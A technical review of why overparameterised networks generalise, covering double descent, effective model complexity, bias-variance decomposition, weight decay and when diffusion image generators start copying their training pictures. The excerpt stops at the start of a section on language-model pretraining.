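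Regularisation improved accuracy more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Inception's top-1 test accuracy was 77.84 per cent with augmentation, dropout and weight decay, 72.95 with augmentation alone, 67.18 with weight decay alone and 59.80 with none of them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap between training and test error.

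A network without explicit regularisation can still predict far better than chance. Regularisation does help, since dropping all of it on ImageNet raised the error from 22 to 40 per cent, but the usual amount doesn't always stop a network from memorising. With dropout and weight decay switched on, Inception fitted 91 per cent of the random ImageNet labels, although the small AlexNet could not fit random CIFAR-10 labels once weight decay was on. A strong enough penalty will stop any network from memorising, but these experiments used the strengths that were common at the time.

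*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis, argues that a limit on what these networks can express cannot explain their success on true labels. The classical idea is that a learner predicts well because it can only express simple patterns. If that were true of these networks, they would have failed to fit the random labels, and the unavoidable test error would have appeared in the training error as well. That error did not appear in training. The objection doesn't apply to Wilson's compression bound, because the bound depends on the particular network that training found.

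Zhang and colleagues also tested the minimum-norm explanation of that success by computing minimum-norm exact fits for kernel machines. On MNIST, the exact fit had a test error of 1.2 per cent, and adding a penalty did not improve it. On CIFAR-10, with features from 32,000 random image filters, the exact fit had an error of 17 per cent, and a ridge penalty reduced it to 15 per cent. Changing the MNIST features with a standard image transform halved the error to 0.6 per cent but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. A small norm can help in choosing among exact fits that use the same features, but not in choosing between sets of features.

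### Effective model complexity

Zhang and colleagues compared a few fixed architectures. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues varied network size, training length and the number of training examples, soon after Belkin and colleagues had named double descent in work on MNIST. They mainly used ResNet18s, which are 18-layer convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They varied the width of these networks up to the standard 64 filters per layer in the first block. In the best-known experiment, they gave 15 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, used data augmentation but no weight decay, and trained every network for 4,000 epochs, or passes over the training data.

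As the networks widened, test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak came at the width where the network could barely fit all its training labels, including the wrong ones. Wider networks still reproduced all the wrong labels but made fewer test errors.

The figure for this experiment shows errors measured against test labels with the same 15 per cent of mistakes, so a perfect classifier would have an error of 15 per cent. If a classifier's error on true labels is e, its error on these labels is 0.15 + 0.83e. The curve has the same shape on either scale.

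To predict where such peaks occur, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples n on which its average training error is at most ε, a small number. In practice they used ε = 0.1. For least squares with d features, the effective complexity is d, so the peak at 500 examples in the regression with 500 features fits the definition. For a neural network it depends on everything that affects the fit:

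- A wider network or longer training raises it.
- Wrong labels lower it, because they are harder to fit than true ones.
- Augmentation lowers it, because the network has to fit many versions of each picture.

The hypothesis is that any change that increases effective complexity lowers the test error if that complexity is well below or well above the actual number of examples. If the two are close, an increase may lower or raise the error.

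The hypothesis explains why label noise moves the peak to larger networks, which parameter count alone cannot explain. But Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to choose ε, did not define "well below" or "well above", and could find a network's effective complexity only by training it. The third part of the hypothesis allows any outcome, so experiments can contradict only the first two.

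Wrong labels made the peak much clearer. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the ResNets' error only levelled off near the threshold. OpenAI, where some of the research took place, describes the peak without added noise as small and easy to miss. But on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, both ResNets and simpler convolutional networks had a peak even without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore think of adding noise as a way of making the task harder. If a fixed but complicated rule had produced the wrong labels, a perfect classifier could predict them, but a network that could not express the rule would behave as if they were random.

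### Longer training and more examples

Training longer raises the effective complexity, so a single network can pass through the peak as it trains. A large ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent wrong labels improved at first, got worse as it began to fit the wrong labels, and then improved again. Nakkiran and colleagues call this epoch-wise double descent. In some cases, such as one with 10 per cent wrong labels, the final error was lower than the first minimum. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the data by the end of training had the classical U-shaped error curve, and a small one improved throughout.

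Adding examples leaves the network unchanged but raises the threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, to translate transcripts of talks from German into English, without adding noise. Training on 18,000 sentences generally gave a lower test loss than training on 4,000, but fitting 18,000 sentences takes a larger model, so the peak in test loss moved to larger models. Some intermediate-sized models could easily fit 4,000 sentences but only just fit 18,000, and these did worse when trained on the larger set.

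For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of widths, where four times as many photographs did not reduce the error when training ran to completion. More data did help networks narrower or wider than this range. The mechanism is the same as in the regression with 500 features, but here the range of affected sample sizes depends on how long the network trains.

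### What constraints did to the peak

With the best possible stopping time, most of these peaks vanished, though one survived for ResNets on CIFAR-100 with its original labels. Stopping keeps the training error above zero, so the network never reaches its threshold. The translation models always did better with more sentences if training stopped at the right moment. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) takes these results as a reason to think that double descent seldom matters in practice, and suggests that the usual constraints may be why studies of ever-larger vision models generally do not show it.

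Finding the best time to stop training requires held-out examples with reliable labels, and stopping when the error first rises can be a mistake if it would later have fallen further. Nakkiran and colleagues argued that early stopping helps only in a narrow band of models near the interpolation threshold. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results do not fit this well. Their Inception network with weight decay reached 72.57 per cent accuracy during training but ended at 67.18 per cent. The higher figure is slightly optimistic because they picked it using the test images. On CIFAR-10, they saw no gain from stopping early.

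Augmentation moved the peak to wider networks, as the definition of effective complexity predicts, but did not remove it. A network well past the threshold without augmentation can therefore be close to it with augmentation, although augmentation usually lowers the error overall.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained convolutional networks of every width with the same weight decay strength, 0.0005, and the peak in test error remained. When the strength varied from zero to 0.1 on one ResNet18, the error changed much as it did with model size, because a weaker penalty also raises the effective complexity. The peak nearly vanished when Nakkiran and colleagues tuned the strength for each width in their 2020 study of optimal penalties, so a single strength is not a fair test of what weight decay can do.

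### Measuring bias and variance in networks

In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer on 50 resampled versions of each training set, without weight decay, dropout or augmentation. As in Neal's 2019 study, bias and variance both fell with width, even with only 100 training digits, whereas the classical account predicts that variance rises with width.

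To find out why, Neal and colleagues split the variance into two parts. Two networks can disagree because they saw different examples or because they started from different random weights:

variance = average over training sets of (variance across random starts) + variance across training sets of (average prediction over random starts)

They trained ten networks from different starting weights on each of ten training sets, 100 networks for each width, to estimate how much predictions varied with the starting weights and with the training sample. Once the networks were over-parameterised, the variation due to starting weights shrank as they widened, while the variation due to the sample rose slowly and levelled off. Wide networks are thus more consistent mainly because their starting weights matter less.

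Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured the same quantities in deeper networks in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. They split the CIFAR-10 training set in half, trained a ResNet34 on each half and estimated the variance as half the squared distance between the two outputs. They repeated this for three random splits. As the networks widened, bias fell steadily, while variance first rose and then fell. Neal and colleagues' plots show traces of the same rise and fall in variance.

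The shape of the test error depends on whether bias or variance is larger. On the original labels, bias was so much larger than variance that the error fell with width. Wrong labels increased the variance, which rises and then falls with width, until it outweighed the falling bias and the error showed double descent. This explains why Nakkiran and colleagues needed label noise to see a clear peak on CIFAR-10. Depth had a different effect from width, with deeper ResNets having lower bias and slightly higher variance. Their error usually fell because the bias changed more.

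A simple model shows how variance can rise and fall without any noise. Suppose the true output is a weighted sum of d inputs with a total variance of 1. The network has p hidden units with random, fixed incoming weights, the penalty is tiny and the number of examples per input is unlimited. The network then learns exactly the part of the true pattern that its p units can express. Write γ for p/d. Below γ = 1, a random set of units captures a fraction γ of the pattern on average, so:

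squared bias = (1 − γ)²

variance = γ(1 − γ)

total error = 1 − γ

The variance is highest when there are half as many units as inputs, and zero once there are as many units as inputs. All of it comes from the random first layer, since the sample is unlimited. In Neal and colleagues' terms, this is variance from random starts.

### Two good penalties with a bad one between them

If weight decay controls effective complexity, varying the penalty on a fixed network should also produce a peak in the error. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent wrong labels. As they weakened the penalty from a very strong setting, the test error fell, rose and fell again. The network did about equally well with a penalty in the usual range and with a much stronger one, and worse in between. A ResNet18 showed the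 same pattern, and the five-layer network showed a weaker version of it on CIFAR-100 with the original labels.

They traced the effect to parts of a model that need different penalties. In linear regression with many more examples than features, each feature contributes its own U-shaped curve to the error, and the sum of two U-shapes can have two low points. Take two features whose true contributions to the output both have variance 1. The first has variance 1 and a coefficient of 1, and the second has variance 0.0001 and a coefficient of 100. Let the noise variance divided by the sample size be 0.5, and add the penalty to the average squared error. Yilmaz and Heckel's formula gives these values:

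| Penalty | Excess risk from feature 1 | Excess risk from feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| 0.00005 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A penalty of 0.5 suits the first feature but wipes out the second. A penalty of 0.01 is too weak to restrain the first feature and still too strong for the second. A search that covered only penalties above 0.01 would settle on 0.5 and miss the better value. Giving each feature its own best penalty, 0.5 and 0.00005, removes the second low point and lowers the total to 0.67. Wu and Xu's weighted ridge penalty works for the same reason.

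Yilmaz and Heckel found a similar remedy for a two-layer network trained on artificial data. Penalising the second layer more than the first removed the double descent and lowered the best error. They had to tune the two strengths because no formula gives them for a network. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, early stopping removed the peak over penalty strengths, and tuned weight decay removed the peak over epochs. Using both gave a much lower error than either alone, so they aren't interchangeable in practice. In linear regression, the two methods match exactly only if each feature has its own penalty. Dropout, which they tested on the same network and data, gave an ordinary U-shaped curve, with the lowest error when the network dropped 40 per cent of its units.

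### Very wide networks that get worse again

The effective complexity hypothesis implies that widening a network always helps once it is far past the threshold. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that the test loss can rise again in very wide networks, which they called the final ascent. ResNet34s trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent wrong labels showed ordinary double descent with a weight decay of 0.0005, but at 0.001 the loss rose again at large widths.

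Xue and colleagues explain why a constraint meant to protect against noise can make noise more of a problem. They use Yang and colleagues' random-first-layer model, adding noisy labels and a real penalty. The noise adds a term to the variance that keeps growing with width, while the rest of the variance rises and then falls. If the noise is large relative to the sample size, the growing term eventually outweighs the falling bias.

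The table gives the test error from these formulas, measured against true outputs, when the noise variance divided by the number of examples per input is 0.5. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Hidden units per input | Weak penalty (0.05) | Strong penalty (1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.553 |
| 1.5 | 0.442 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.396 |
| 4 | 0.484 | 0.362 |
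| 10 | 0.495 | 0.417 |
| 50 | 0.499 | 0.481 |

The strong penalty makes the final ascent steeper because it helps networks of intermediate width most. The strongly penalised network is still better at every width from two hidden units per input upwards.

The penalty has less effect on wide networks because spreading the same output over more units lowers the sum of squared weights. When there are many hidden units per input, the network multiplies the least-squares estimate by about γ/(γ + λ), where λ is the penalty in the table. At λ = 1, this factor is 0.8 for γ = 4 and 0.98 for γ = 50, which is almost no shrinkage. If the penalty rises in proportion to the width, to 25 at γ = 50, the error there drops to 0.335, lower than anything in the table. The final ascent in this model therefore comes from holding the penalty fixed while the network grows. Xue and colleagues did not tune the penalty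 for each width in their image experiments, so those experiments do not show whether tuning would remove the ascent in real networks.

The final ascent weakened with more data. With 60 per cent wrong labels, it appeared when Xue and colleagues used a twentieth of the training set, but not with half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10. On the full CIFAR-10 set with 40 per cent wrong labels, the loss rose again only when the errors depended on the class, as human labelling errors often do. When the same share of errors was spread evenly, the ascent returned under a training method for noisy labels that keeps a network's predictions close to its early ones.

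In the linear model, randomly reducing the number of trainable weights had the same effect as a stronger penalty, and keeping half of them trainable was equivalent to doubling λ. In image networks, training fewer weights worked better than a stronger penalty, and the lowest loss came from wide networks with few trainable weights.

These results count against the hypothesis only if the widest networks had fitted their training data, which a strong penalty can prevent. The main curves show test loss, which gives heavy weight to confident mistakes, so it can rise even if the network doesn't misclassify more images. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports a final ascent in networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs, so a final ascent doesn't require class labels.

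### Where a network keeps the wrong labels

More recent work has looked inside the networks to see how one can memorise thousands of wrong labels and still classify new images well. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) gave 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained three fully connected networks, with three, five and seven layers of weights. They tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately.

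The seven-layer network learned only the correctly labelled images in its first 100 epochs. It then fitted the wrong labels until about epoch 7,000, while the test loss rose. After that the test loss fell again, even though the network still reproduced the wrong labels. The two smaller networks also learned the correct labels first, and by the end they fitted both kinds of label about as well. But their test loss never fell a second time, even after a million epochs. The smallest has about 3.7 million parameters, seven times the interpolation threshold by the usual count, so neither an exact fit nor a large surplus of parameters guarantees that the test loss will fall again.

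Kubo and colleagues then compared the networks' internal signals for, say, frogs labelled as frogs and frogs labelled as something else. These signals moved apart during training, most strongly in the layers near the output. Test images that the network classified correctly produced signals close to those of the correctly labelled training images. The larger networks thus seem to process mislabelled images separately, which keeps the memorised mistakes from affecting new images. This can't be the whole explanation, because the five-layer network separated the signals about as well as the seven-layer one and did not recover.

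Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, also find most of the damage near the output. They checked whether test images that were nearest neighbours in one network's hidden layer were also close together in another's. In very wide networks, the hidden layers learned with moderate label noise were almost as informative as those learned with correct labels. The scores used to choose the class differed much more, and the difference grew with the noise. When all the labels were random, however, the hidden layers carried less information than untrained layers.

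If most of the damage is in the last layer, a uniform penalty on every layer is poorly targeted. Yilmaz and Heckel got a better result with a stronger penalty on the second layer, which is consistent with this, but they used a much smaller network and artificial data.

The form of the penalty can also matter. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) penalises the sum of each weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along independent directions. This pushes weak directions to zero and leaves a simpler matrix. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared singular values, so it shrinks strong directions most and rarely removes weak ones. On MNIST, the spectral penalty's advantage over ordinary weight decay grew with the share of wrong labels, reaching 17.78 percentage points at 60 per cent, and the networks memorised fewer wrong labels. The tests assumed no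 correctly labelled validation set, which rules out the early stopping that removed most of Nakkiran and colleagues' peaks.

Training can stop on individual examples instead of stopping altogether. The method in *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) drops each training example once the network has learned it well. On CIFAR-100 with 10 per cent wrong labels, it reduced the computation needed for training and matched the accuracy of ordinary training. It doesn't protect against label noise, because with more wrong labels the network began to overfit before any example met the criterion for dropping it.

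Double descent with wrong labels also occurs outside image classification. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found it in networks learning modular arithmetic, for several optimisers, activation functions and noise levels. Models too small to fit all the data often gave the correct answer even for training examples with wrong labels. A network that cannot memorise mislabelled examples is therefore more useful for finding them than a larger one with a lower test error. A stronger penalty can serve the same purpose in a large network, because it lowers the effective complexity.

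## Image generators, where an exact fit means copying the training set

The classifiers in the previous section could memorise thousands of wrong labels and still sort new photographs well, but an image generator that memorises its training pictures just reproduces them. Many widely used image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and make new ones by starting from pure noise. Unless the data set is enormous, their training objective rules out benign overfitting, in which an exact fit to noisy data does little harm, even though the training is a form of regression.

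### Learning to remove noise

At each training step, the software picks a training picture x and a noise level σ, and adds random noise z, scaled by σ, to every pixel. The network receives the noisy picture y = x + σz and outputs a guess D(y) at the clean one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error

‖D(x + σz) − x‖²

averaged over pictures and noise. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) describes training in this form. Many systems predict the noise instead, which is equivalent because either guess determines the other.

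To make a picture, the software starts from strong noise and lowers the noise level in steps. At each step it keeps the network's guess and a shrinking share of what remains:

new y = D(y) + (σ_new/σ)(y − D(y))

At the last step σ_new is zero, so the finished picture is D(y).

The best possible D for a finite training set has an exact formula. Fix a noisy picture y. Any training picture xᵢ could have produced it, with a likelihood proportional to

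qᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

The network has to give one answer for y, and that answer adds an amount proportional to Σ qᵢ‖D − xᵢ‖² to the loss. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) sets the derivative with respect to D to zero, which gives Σ qᵢ(D − xᵢ) = 0, or

D(y) = Σ qᵢxᵢ / Σ qᵢ

The exact minimiser is therefore a weighted average of the training pictures, with the closest ones weighted most. As σ shrinks, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest picture.

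Suppose the training set is two one-pixel pictures with values −1 and +1, and generation starts at y = 0.5.

| Noise level σ | y | Weight on +1 | D(y) | Next noise level | Next y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The result is +1, a training picture. Every starting point except one exactly halfway between −1 and +1 ends at one of those two values, even if real pictures take all the values in between.

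### Why the exact fit cannot be harmless

In the earlier regressions, many exact fits passed through the same training points, and the minimum-norm one was often good. Here the training noise reaches every point in pixel space, so only one denoiser minimises the loss. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) shows this for linear denoisers. When there are fewer training pictures than pixels, the pictures don't vary at all in some directions. The only variation there is noise, so the denoiser learns to erase everything in those directions, including real detail in new pictures.

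Suppose pictures have 1,000 independent pixels with mean 0 and variance 1, and we add noise with σ = 0.1 to a new one. Leaving the noise in place gives a squared error of 0.01 per pixel. The exact minimiser replaces the new picture with an unrelated training picture, which gives an error of about 2 per pixel.

Farghly and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any network. If the training and test losses are both small, the number of training pictures n must be at least

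(8√d σ)^(−d′/2)

where d is the number of pixel values, d′ is the number of independent ways in which the pictures vary, and σ is roughly the lowest noise level that counts in the loss. If the bracket equals 0.1 and d′ is 30, n must be at least 10¹⁵. The constants are loose, though. With 3,072 pixel values and a lowest noise level of about 0.0045, which is typical of popular implementations, the bracket is about 2 and the bound demands nothing. For pictures of ordinary size the case rests more on experiments. Farghly and colleagues trained denoisers of increasing width to convergence on part of CIFAR-10. The narrowest drew poor pictures, wider ones drew good new pictures, and the widest copied the training set. The test error followed the classical U-shape.

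### Good pictures first, copies later

Real generators produce new pictures, so their training must stop short of the exact minimiser. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) tracked when a network learns to generate pictures and when it starts to copy its training set. They used celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale, with n between 128 and 32,768. They trained U-Nets, which are convolutional networks that shrink a picture to a coarse version and then rebuild it.

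Picture quality was measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses features from an image classifier to compare generated pictures with real ones. A lower FID is better. A generated picture counted as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training picture as from its second nearest.

The four-million-parameter network reached its best FID after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. It began copying training images much later, after roughly 300 steps per image in the set.

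| Training pictures | Copying begins after about | Multiple of the time needed to draw well |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 150,000 steps | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 310,000 steps | 3 |
| 8,192 | 2.5 million steps | 25 |
| 32,768 | 9.8 million steps | 98 |

At n = 1,024, the network had an FID of 35.1 after 190,000 steps and produced no copies of training images. After 1.62 million steps, 47.2 per cent of its pictures were copies. The test loss began to rise some time before the network produced any copies, so overfitting the loss and copying pictures are separate events. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) makes the same distinction in theory.

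Doubling the network's width roughly halved both the training time it needed to draw well and the time before it started copying. By these figures, the two times are equal at about 300 training pictures, at every width tested (1 to 16 million parameters). With fewer pictures, the network starts copying before it draws well, so no stopping time gives good pictures without copying.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same pattern with a much larger network, of about half a billion parameters, trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Copying again began at a time proportional to n. When they trained on 16,384 pictures and stopped at that point, the FID was 5.4 and there were no copies. They also trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Given the same starting noise, the two networks generated nearly identical pictures until copying began. In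 bias-variance terms, the variance due to the training sample was small until then and grew afterwards.

### Why more pictures delay copying

To copy its training pictures, a network has to learn a sharp feature around each one that pulls nearby noisy pictures towards it. It can learn that feature only from noisy versions of that picture, which make up 1/n of the loss, where n is the number of training pictures. It learns what the pictures have in common, such as where eyes sit in a face, from all of them together, so that signal doesn't weaken as n grows.

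Favero and colleagues made this precise for kernel regression, which approximates very wide networks. Gradient descent learns each pattern at a speed proportional to how strongly the data express it. With n training pictures, the shared patterns have a fixed strength, but the strength of picture-specific patterns is proportional to 1/n, so the time to learn them grows at least in proportion to n. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same separation in learning times for a network with a random first layer. In that model, copying disappears once the pictures outnumber the random features, however long training lasts, because the network can no longer express the exact minimiser.

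A larger training set therefore makes explicit regularisation less necessary. Suppose a developer can train Bonnaire and colleagues' four-million-parameter network for at most two million steps. With fewer than about 6,700 pictures, copying starts within that limit, so the developer has to stop early or constrain the network in some other way. With more pictures, training ends before copying starts.

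This works only if the number of training steps grows more slowly than the dataset. If a developer keeps the batch size and the number of passes through the data the same, doubling the dataset also doubles the steps, so the risk of copying stays the same.

It is unclear whether the start of copying depends more on the number of training steps or on the number of passes through the data. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) found that the number of steps before copying began on CIFAR-10 was inversely proportional to the batch size, which points to passes. Favero and colleagues report that this number stayed the same from small batches up to the whole data set. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the copying time grew in proportion to n even when they used every picture at every step, so repetition alone cannot explain the delay.

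### Where the peak went

Farghly and colleagues found a U-shaped test error where other models show double descent. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, did find a peak, but at a size few people would reach.

Normal training draws fresh noise each time a picture comes up. Urfin and colleagues instead gave each of the n pictures m fixed noise patterns, so that the network saw only nm different noisy pictures. With m = 1 the task is ordinary regression. In practice m is about the number of passes through the data, which they put at about 2,000 for standard models of CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet pictures. They then compared three losses:

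- The training loss, on the nm fixed noisy pictures.
- The loss on the training pictures with fresh noise, which measures how far the network is from the copying denoiser.
- The test loss, on new pictures with fresh noise.

The theory covers a network with p random features, where training adjusts only the output coefficients and the images are pure Gaussian noise. It gives formulas for all three losses in the limit where p, n and the number of pixels d are all large. These formulas come from the replica method of statistical physics, which isn't fully rigorous but has a good record on problems like this one. Each feature has d output coefficients, so there are pd numbers to adjust and nmd to match. The peak comes at p = nm, where the two counts are equal.

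| Random features p | Test loss | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than n | Falls to its minimum | Falls | Rises |
| Between n and nm | Rises | Starts to grow | Rises steeply |
| About nm | Peaks | Keeps growing | Peaks |
| More than nm | Falls, but stays above its minimum | Levels off at a high value | Falls, then levels off |

In the regressions of earlier sections, bias did not rise again once the model was past the threshold. Here it does, because a larger network gets closer to the wrong target, a denoiser that copies training images. In the example with 1,000 pixels, the copying denoiser's answers, averaged over many training sets, give an almost blank picture, which differs from the true one by a squared error of about 1 per pixel. The scatter of its individual answers adds about 1 more. The lower the noise level, the larger this total is relative to the small error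 of a good denoiser.

Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting. The implicit regularisation that helps large models in regression still operates and makes the loss on training pictures with fresh noise very small, but the denoiser that minimises that loss copies the training set.

Experiments on the CelebA faces tested the theory with U-Nets of 29,000 to 240 million parameters. With 2,048 pictures (n) and eight noise patterns for each (m), nmd is about 17 million, where d is the number of values in a picture. The peak came at about that many parameters. In larger models, the test loss settled above its earlier minimum. The main differences from the theory were that the height of the U-Nets' peak depended on n and that their bias also peaked before levelling off.

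The position of the peak explains the disagreement with Farghly and colleagues, whose analysis assumes unlimited fresh noise. As m grows, the peak moves to larger models until only the U-shape remains. For the full CIFAR-10 training set with m = 2,000, nmd is about 300 billion parameters, 600 times the size of Favero and colleagues' network. The count is rough for convolutional networks, which reuse their weights across the picture, but by this estimate practical models are on the rising part of the curve, well before the peak.

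### What the usual remedies cost

Large networks are still useful if they are regularised. In Urfin and colleagues' theory, using the best ridge penalty for each p removed the peak and made the test loss fall steadily as the model grew, much as it did in linear regression. Stopping U-Net training at the lowest test loss had the same effect. The best large regularised model had a lower test loss than every unregularised one.

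Stopping training at the lowest test loss can make the pictures worse, however. In a U-Net with 1.8 million parameters, trained on 2,048 faces, the FID kept improving long after the test loss had started to rise. Throughout, fewer than one in a thousand generated pictures was a copy, so in this case stopping early reduced quality and prevented almost no copying.

FID is no safer a guide, because a network that copies its training pictures scores well on it. Marion and Wu found almost no difference between FID measured against the training set and against the test set, even as the network began to copy. They also saw FID fall, rise and fall again during training on CIFAR-10, for reasons they could not identify. A developer with few pictures needs a separate check for copies.

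Early stopping also cannot make up for too little data. Favero and colleagues trained networks on strings from an artificial grammar with nested rules, so they could check whether each output was valid. About 4,096 strings were enough to learn one version of the grammar. Networks trained on more than that produced valid new strings before they began to copy. With fewer, the share of valid strings rose only when the network was copying its training set. Stopping earlier gave strings that followed the local rules but broke the larger-scale ones, much as an undertrained face generator draws plausible eyes in an inconsistent face.

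In Marion and Wu's tests of networks with 3 million to 201 million parameters, larger networks began copying their training images sooner but produced better images before that point. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that networks of width 4,096 had memorised over 95 per cent of their training data within 4,000 passes, while networks of width 256 had barely reached 10 per cent after 100,000. A large network is usually the better choice if training stops in time, but a small one leaves more room for error in choosing when to stop.

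The evidence on weight decay is mixed. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023), strengths from zero to 0.001 made little difference on CIFAR-10. At a strength of 0.00001, 91.67 per cent of generated pictures were copies when the model was trained on 1,000 pictures, and 61.63 per cent when it was trained on 2,000, so doubling the data reduced copying more than any penalty in that range. These penalties may have been too weak. In *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025), the value of a penalty depended on the sample size. With 3,200 examples, wide networks with light weight decay copied heavily, while a suitable width and penalty prevented the copying and improved the fit to new data. With 10,000 examples, wider networks did better and strong weight decay did harm.

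Most diffusion models use one network for all noise levels, which provides some regularisation. Farghly and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, sharing weights across levels acts like a ridge penalty at the low levels, where copying happens. They also trained a U-Net, without the noise level as an input, over wider and wider ranges of noise. Its test error at the lowest level fell at first and then rose, so this constraint can also be too strong.

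### From small experiments to deployed generators

Most of these experiments used at most a few tens of thousands of tiny pictures. Larger experiments fit the same pattern. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) reports that, on ImageNet pictures, the copying share of the largest model fell from 88 per cent with ten training pictures to 0.4 per cent with 1,000 and zero with 4,000. Image quality, measured by FID, kept improving after that, from 59.9 with 4,000 pictures to 28.5 with 250,000.

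Marion and Wu think the question of why large generators don't copy is essentially solved, because the copying time grows with the data until no realistic budget reaches it. This seems right for a typical picture in a large data set, but not for every picture. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion, a public generator trained on 160 million pictures. It concentrated on pictures that appeared many times in the training data, which earlier work had found to be orders of magnitude more likely to be memorised. The 1/n argument suggests why. A picture that appears 1,000 times carries 1,000 times the usual weight in the loss, as if it belonged to a data set 1,000 times smaller.

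Removing duplicates from the training data does not fully prevent copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted copies from several later systems, including Midjourney v4, and found that even generators trained on de-duplicated data reproduced some pictures largely intact. The copy test in the small experiments would miss some of these cases. If the training set contains the same picture twice, the nearest and second-nearest distances are equal, so the test counts a perfect copy as new.

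A network can retain information about particular training pictures even when none of its samples are copies. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) compares identical networks trained on 100 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. With 2,000 pictures, sampling found no copies, but a measure of how strongly the network retains particular pictures still distinguished training pictures from others.

Fine-tuning a large generator on a small collection of pictures makes n small again. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v2.1 on a limited set of captioned pictures. The loss on held-out pictures eventually diverged from the training loss, and by the end the generated pictures were twice as similar to their nearest training pictures as before. Fine-tuning like this needs early stopping, even though the original training on millions of pictures may not have needed it.

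## Language-model pretraining, with one pass over the data and with many

An image generator starts copying its training pictures only after many passes over them. Large language models usually make only one pass over most of their pretraining text, because their developers have so much of it. Regularisers that help a classifier or a ridge regression then bring little benefit, and some make the model worse. They become useful again when text is scarce and the model has to train on it repeatedly.

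### Why a first pass leaves little to constrain

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position in a text, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 3.4 gives a perplexity of about 30, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 30 equally likely tokens.

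During the first pass over the data, each batch is new text from the same source, so the model's current weights do not depend on it. The loss on the batch before the weights are updated is therefore an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The gradient on the batch is likewise an unbiased estimate of the test-loss gradient, so apart from random noise each step moves the weights downhill on the test loss. On a second pass the weights already depend on the text, so these estimates are no longer unbiased, and the model can lower its training loss by memorising particular passages.

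During the first pass over the data, the model can still learn chance details of a batch, but they do not help it on the next one. Most of the remaining error comes from having too few parameters or too little text, so a constraint against memorising has almost nothing to prevent. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text and found almost no gap between training and test loss, even without weight decay.

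They also trained the same image classifier on between 10,000 and 5 million pictures, always for the same number of steps, so it made 500 passes over the smallest set and one over the largest. With many passes, it fitted the training pictures perfectly with or without weight decay, but weight decay lowered the test error. With a single pass, the gap between training and test error vanished, and weight decay only made training slightly faster. In the regression with 500 features, the benefit of a penalty also faded as the sample grew.

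### Scaling laws without a peak

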